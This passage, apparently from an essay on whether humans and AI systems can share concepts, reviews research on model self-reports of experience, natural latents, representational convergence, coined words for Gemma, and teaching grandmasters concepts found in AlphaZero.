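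The strongest reply is that a model's statements about history and about its own experience have different sources. Texts about history come from people who studied the evidence, while texts about experience describe human experience, not a model's. Petruzella responds that human reports of experience have no outside check either, and that people trust models about history mainly because they can verify the answers. But that seems a good reason to treat the two differently, since it isn't inconsistent to trust a source only on subjects where its record can be checked. The charge of inconsistency works better against people who cite a model's denials of experience as evidence but dismiss its claims to have it.

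The three works name different evidence that would change their conclusions:

| Work | Would support reports of experience | Would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | Activations showing that self-referential prompts produce the processes that theories of consciousness require, such as broadcasting information throughout the system | More claims of experience when role-play components are stronger |
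| Petruzella | Reports that predict behavior, match internal states across situations and appear in models with different designs and training | Reports that follow entirely from the training data, match no internal state or change with trivial rewording |
| Šekrst | Reports that stay the same however the question is framed, without training having made them so | Reports that depend on the framing and on text that developers chose |

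Some of this evidence already exists, but the three would read it differently. Claude 4 Opus ranged from 22 to 100 percent depending on what it had written beforehand. Šekrst could count this as dependence on framing, while Berg and colleagues think mentioning consciousness triggered a trained disclaimer. They also asked models for five adjectives describing their current state, and the answers were more alike across models after the self-referential prompt than in the control conditions. This resembles the agreement Petruzella asks for. But the difference was small (average similarity was 0.66, against 0.59 to 0.63 in the controls), and the models had all learned from human writing, much of it probably the same.

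A better experiment would measure the model's state separately from its words. If the self-referential prompt puts models into a distinctive state, researchers should be able to find that state in the activations, produce it without the prompt, and check whether the models give the same reports. They could then repeat the test with different wording and with models that never learned to deny experience. A positive result would meet Šekrst's demand for a connection between the report and a state, but it wouldn't settle whether the state is an experience, because theories of consciousness disagree about which processes are sufficient for experience.

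## What if no human word fits the machine's concept?

Researchers who looked for "bread" or "fear" in a model's activations started with a human word and searched for a matching state. But a network learns whatever distinctions help it in training, and some of these may have no human name. The networks that invented codes for photographs are a small example, since nobody could say what property their symbols tracked. If people and machines divide up the world differently, a good incentive to use the same word is not enough to give them a shared meaning for it.

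### When one mind's concept fits into another's

Two observers can make the same predictions and still explain what they see with different hidden variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee one observer's hidden variable can be translated into the other's.

Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. We pick a coin without knowing its kind and toss it in two batches of 1,000. The batches are related, because about 600 heads in the first batch make about 600 likely in the second. Once we know the kind of coin, the first batch no longer helps us predict the second. Either batch alone is enough to identify the kind, since the chance that a 60 percent coin lands heads in fewer than half of 1,000 tosses is below one in a billion.

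Wentworth and Lorell call the first property mediation and the second redundancy. A variable that has both is a natural latent. Another of their examples is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. We can estimate it from any small region, and once we know it, the molecules in one region give no further information about those in a distant one.

Now suppose another observer of the coin remembers only the number of heads in the first batch, say 613. This number also makes the batches independent, and it is enough to work out the kind of coin. But you couldn't recover the exact number from the kind of coin, because a 60 percent coin could just as well have landed heads 598 times.

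The theorem generalizes this. A person's summary of the observations is guaranteed to contain the machine's concept under three conditions:

1. The person and the machine assign the same probabilities to the observations and divide them into the same parts.
2. The person's summary makes the parts independent, and so does the machine's.
3. Each part alone is enough to recover the machine's concept.

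The guarantee holds because the person's summary must contain anything the two batches have in common. Otherwise, the batches would still be related given that summary. If each batch alone determines the machine's concept, the concept is one of the things they have in common, so the summary contains it. The third condition is also necessary if the guarantee is to cover every summary a person might use. A person could remember the whole first batch or the whole second batch, since the batches are independent given either one. The machine's concept must therefore follow from each batch alone. If the person's summary also meets the third condition, translation works in both directions.

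Real cases meet these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example in which the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Knowing the exact bias makes the batches independent, but 1,000 tosses determine it only to within about three percentage points. The majority, meaning whichever of heads or tails came up more often, is much easier to recover. After seeing one batch, an observer has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in a batch. But knowing the majority doesn't make the batches independent, since a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time and one that lands heads 95 percent of the time both favor heads.

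Some systems have no natural latent. Suppose that each day is either wet or dry and that the weather stays the same on four days out of five. Every combination of today's and tomorrow's weather sometimes occurs, so there is no informative fact that could be worked out with certainty from today alone and also from tomorrow alone. Yet the days are related, and something has to account for that. Two observers could explain it in different ways, and the theorem wouldn't guarantee a translation between their explanations.

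Natural latents might also explain how children learn words so quickly. Suppose a child describes objects by 20 yes-or-no features. There are about a million possible descriptions, and a word could apply to any set of them, so learning which set would take about a million labeled examples. Children often need only a few, so they must already have a short list of candidates. The online essay *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* suggests that words point to natural latents, which different minds can find independently.

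The essay tests this on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. The same program sorted the flowers into groups twice, from different starting points. Knowing a flower's group in one run reduced the uncertainty about its group in the other from 1.57 bits to 0.22 bits, so the two runs mostly agreed. But they made somewhat different predictions about new flowers, and the essay gives no way to account for this in the theorem. This matters for machines that predict better than people do, because they fail the first condition where their concepts would be most useful.

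### Do networks arrive at the same concepts?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. If it is right, people might find a capable network's concepts familiar, though the evidence comes from comparing networks with one another, not with people.

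Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. They gave 1,024 pictures to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared the resulting vectors. Global measures compare the arrangement of all the vectors. A local measure counts how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbors match those of its caption.

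Larger networks can score higher on the global measures by chance. Their vectors contain more numbers, which raises the similarity even of unrelated networks. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Longer vectors inflate the local measure much less, because unrelated networks would share only about 1 percent of neighbors whatever the vector length.

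To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the score. They then set the zero point at a threshold τ that shuffled pairs rarely exceed:

corrected score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the raw score is below τ

With a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its global similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure. The correlation between capability and shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. The networks' representations became more alike in which things are close to each other, but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026)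 found the same pattern with a measure of distance that follows the local shape of the data.

Shared neighbors would help with teaching words. If someone points to three examples of a new word, a learner with the same neighbors will tend to extend it to the same further cases. But agreement on neighbors doesn't determine where the word should stop applying, and words of degree such as "fairly sure" depend on that boundary.

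Similar vectors may also have different uses. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with each other before and after they reached a decision. Their similarity was 0.875 before and 0.274 after, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The models seem to have taken in the question in similar ways and then processed it differently. The study used one of the global measures that Gröger and colleagues criticize, so the first figure may be too high, but that wouldn't easily explain such a large drop.

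*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what networks are supposed to converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar structures don't settle what they represent. Two networks could both group photographs of cows together because of the cows or because of the grass behind them. The paper recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

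Chess offers some evidence that machine concepts partly overlap with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the activations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to between 50 and 65 percent. The later layers do more to determine the move, so the network may be choosing moves with concepts that human players don't have.

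### Giving a model a new word

People often coin a word when they need one, as with "doomscrolling". Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did the same for a language model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. Their method has four steps:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary. Its vector starts as a copy of the vector for an ordinary word, such as "single".
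2. Collect questions that end with a request for an answer of the new kind, each paired with an answer that fits and an ordinary one that doesn't. For short answers, for example, the fitting answers are all brief.
3. Adjust the new word's vector until the model favors the fitting answers. Everything else in the model stays fixed.
4. Ask the model what the word means, then replace the word in the request with the model's definition and see whether the answers change in the same way.

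The last step, plug-in evaluation, measures how much a word or definition closes the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The model normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, while the training examples of one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. A word that brought the model's average down to 15.8 would close (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65 percent, of the gap.

For each of seven kinds of answer, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on 700 questions and tested it on 100 others. They asked the model for synonyms and gave it a questionnaire about the word. A stronger model then turned the questionnaire replies into a longer definition.

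| Kind of answer | New word | Longer definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well in all but one case, and most of the longer definitions did too, although nobody had trained the model to define the words. For wrong answers, the model described a "complete lack of understanding of the prompt", which is close to what a person would say. The definition built from its replies more than closed the gap, partly because it included requests for random words and misspellings. A definition can therefore score well without describing the same kind of answer as the examples.

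The single synonyms were often strange. In an early experiment, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that called for one-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, adds that asking for a "single-sentence" answer doesn't produce the same terse tone, so in that respect "lack" describes the new word's effect better than the plain English phrase does.

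Some of the other odd synonyms may come from the starting word. The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and the model's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", none of which closed more than 2 percent of the gap. The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". These did make the answers shorter, but the model may have listed them because of the starting word rather than because of what it had learned.

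Conversely, some sensible synonyms worked poorly. For a word that calls for long answers, "lengthy" closed only 13 percent of the gap, and "detailed" made the answers slightly shorter.

Plug-in evaluation has the same limit as the reconstruction score for English descriptions of activations, because the receiver in both cases is a network. To find out whether a definition has shared meaning, researchers would also have to test it on people. For example, people could read the definition and then pick out from a mixed set the answers that the new word had produced, a test that "lack" would probably fail.

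Most of these concepts already had English names, so the experiment mainly shows that a new word can carry a familiar concept. Hewitt and colleagues also trained three words together, one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. The third concept is closer to a machine's own, since no ordinary word describes it. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when its prompt used the new word, and 28 percent when its prompt contained examples instead. When people asked for all three qualities at once, a combined score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples. People can therefore use a word for a machine's preference, and combine it with other words, before anyone can describe what the preferred answers have in common.

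### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Before people can learn a concept that only a machine has, someone has to find it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that human players might lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

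Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones. They looked for a vector *v* that scores the better continuation at least as high at every step:

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ is the activation at a position on the better path, and *z*⁻ is the activation at the same depth on the worse one. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Many vectors satisfy the inequality, so the search favored those with few large entries. Such a vector is meant to represent what the preferred plan achieves or, with the inequality reversed, what it avoids.

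Most of the candidates were of little use, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the best moves for that concept. They trained it on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then compared how well they could rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept only the vectors they could rebuild better from AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 27.1 percent of those remaining.

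The grandmasters never got a name or a description for any concept. They first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
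| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and planned to retreat to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, which later makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. Players know both provocations and sacrifices, but they wouldn't normally combine them like this. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two plans have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four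 afterward.

The study was small and had no comparison group. Seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions might have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, regardless of the concept they illustrated. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think it less likely with players who already search for unusual ideas. They did run a comparison for the student network, which learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would have made the result far more convincing.

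### Learning the concept instead of translating it

Ayonrinde (2025) proposes this kind of teaching more generally in *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*. A good explanation of a network has to be faithful to the network, understandable to its reader, and well communicated. Ayonrinde argues that researchers concentrate on faithfulness and should also use the network's representations to teach people new concepts. In signaling terms, the receiver would learn to recognize more states, so the sender wouldn't be limited to the old vocabulary.

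In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever explain why translation alone might not be enough. They imagine a community in which people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and finds a crucial factor that shows up in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, but it might also fit none of the categories people have, in which case no English phrase would have the same content as the AI's concept.

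Cappelen and Dever argue that a system's concepts may match no human word even if its output is in English. A system that prints "Lucie is high risk" might be using these words for a category of its own. One objection is that with enough evidence about a speaker's behavior, an interpreter can always work out a translation. Cappelen and Dever reply that the interpreter may have no category that matches the speaker's. This way of interpreting also relies on the speaker's beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have neither.

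They see two ways to communicate anyway. The first, which they call bridging, is to find a human content that is close enough to the machine's or covers part of it, as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. The second is integration, in which people adopt the machine's concept. People might define "gloobish" as whatever the system detects when its red light flashes. Or they might let the system's use fix what the word refers to, without including the system in the definition.

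The word for answers that Gemini finds probable shows that the second approach can work, at least for giving instructions. People can use the word by relying on the machine, as they would with "gloobish". But if they have to consult the machine every time, they can't notice when it applies the word wrongly. The grandmasters, however, had to choose moves in new positions without AlphaZero's help, so the chess study gives some support to Ayonrinde's proposal that people can learn from a machine's representations.

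It is weaker evidence against concepts that people can't learn. The search could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, and the filters kept only those that a weaker network could learn from a small set of examples. The filters would therefore have removed concepts that are hard to teach before the grandmasters saw them. The discarded 97.6 percent don't show that such concepts are common either, since many were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

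A model's failure to define a concept is weak evidence that the concept is alien to humans. Gemma's longer definition of the word for frequent use of "like" closed only 32 percent of the gap, although anyone could describe the concept in a few words. The model had learned the behavior without being able to describe it. Researchers would have to rule out this kind of failure before concluding that a concept has no human equivalent, for example by letting people study the model's answers and write their own definition.

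Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't rule out alien content. It doesn't apply to the case of the shorter lives, because the system predicts deaths that people can't. If people learned to make the same predictions, and the factor met the theorem's other conditions, their summary of the evidence would have to contain the factor. But they might need a very complicated formula to extract it, and they would still need a new word for everyday use.

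Choosing AlphaZero's move doesn't prove that a grandmaster has AlphaZero's concept, because a familiar idea might lead to the same move in most of the puzzles. A stronger test would include positions where the new concept and the nearest familiar one lead to different moves. It would also compare grandmasters who had studied the new concept with others who had studied a different one.
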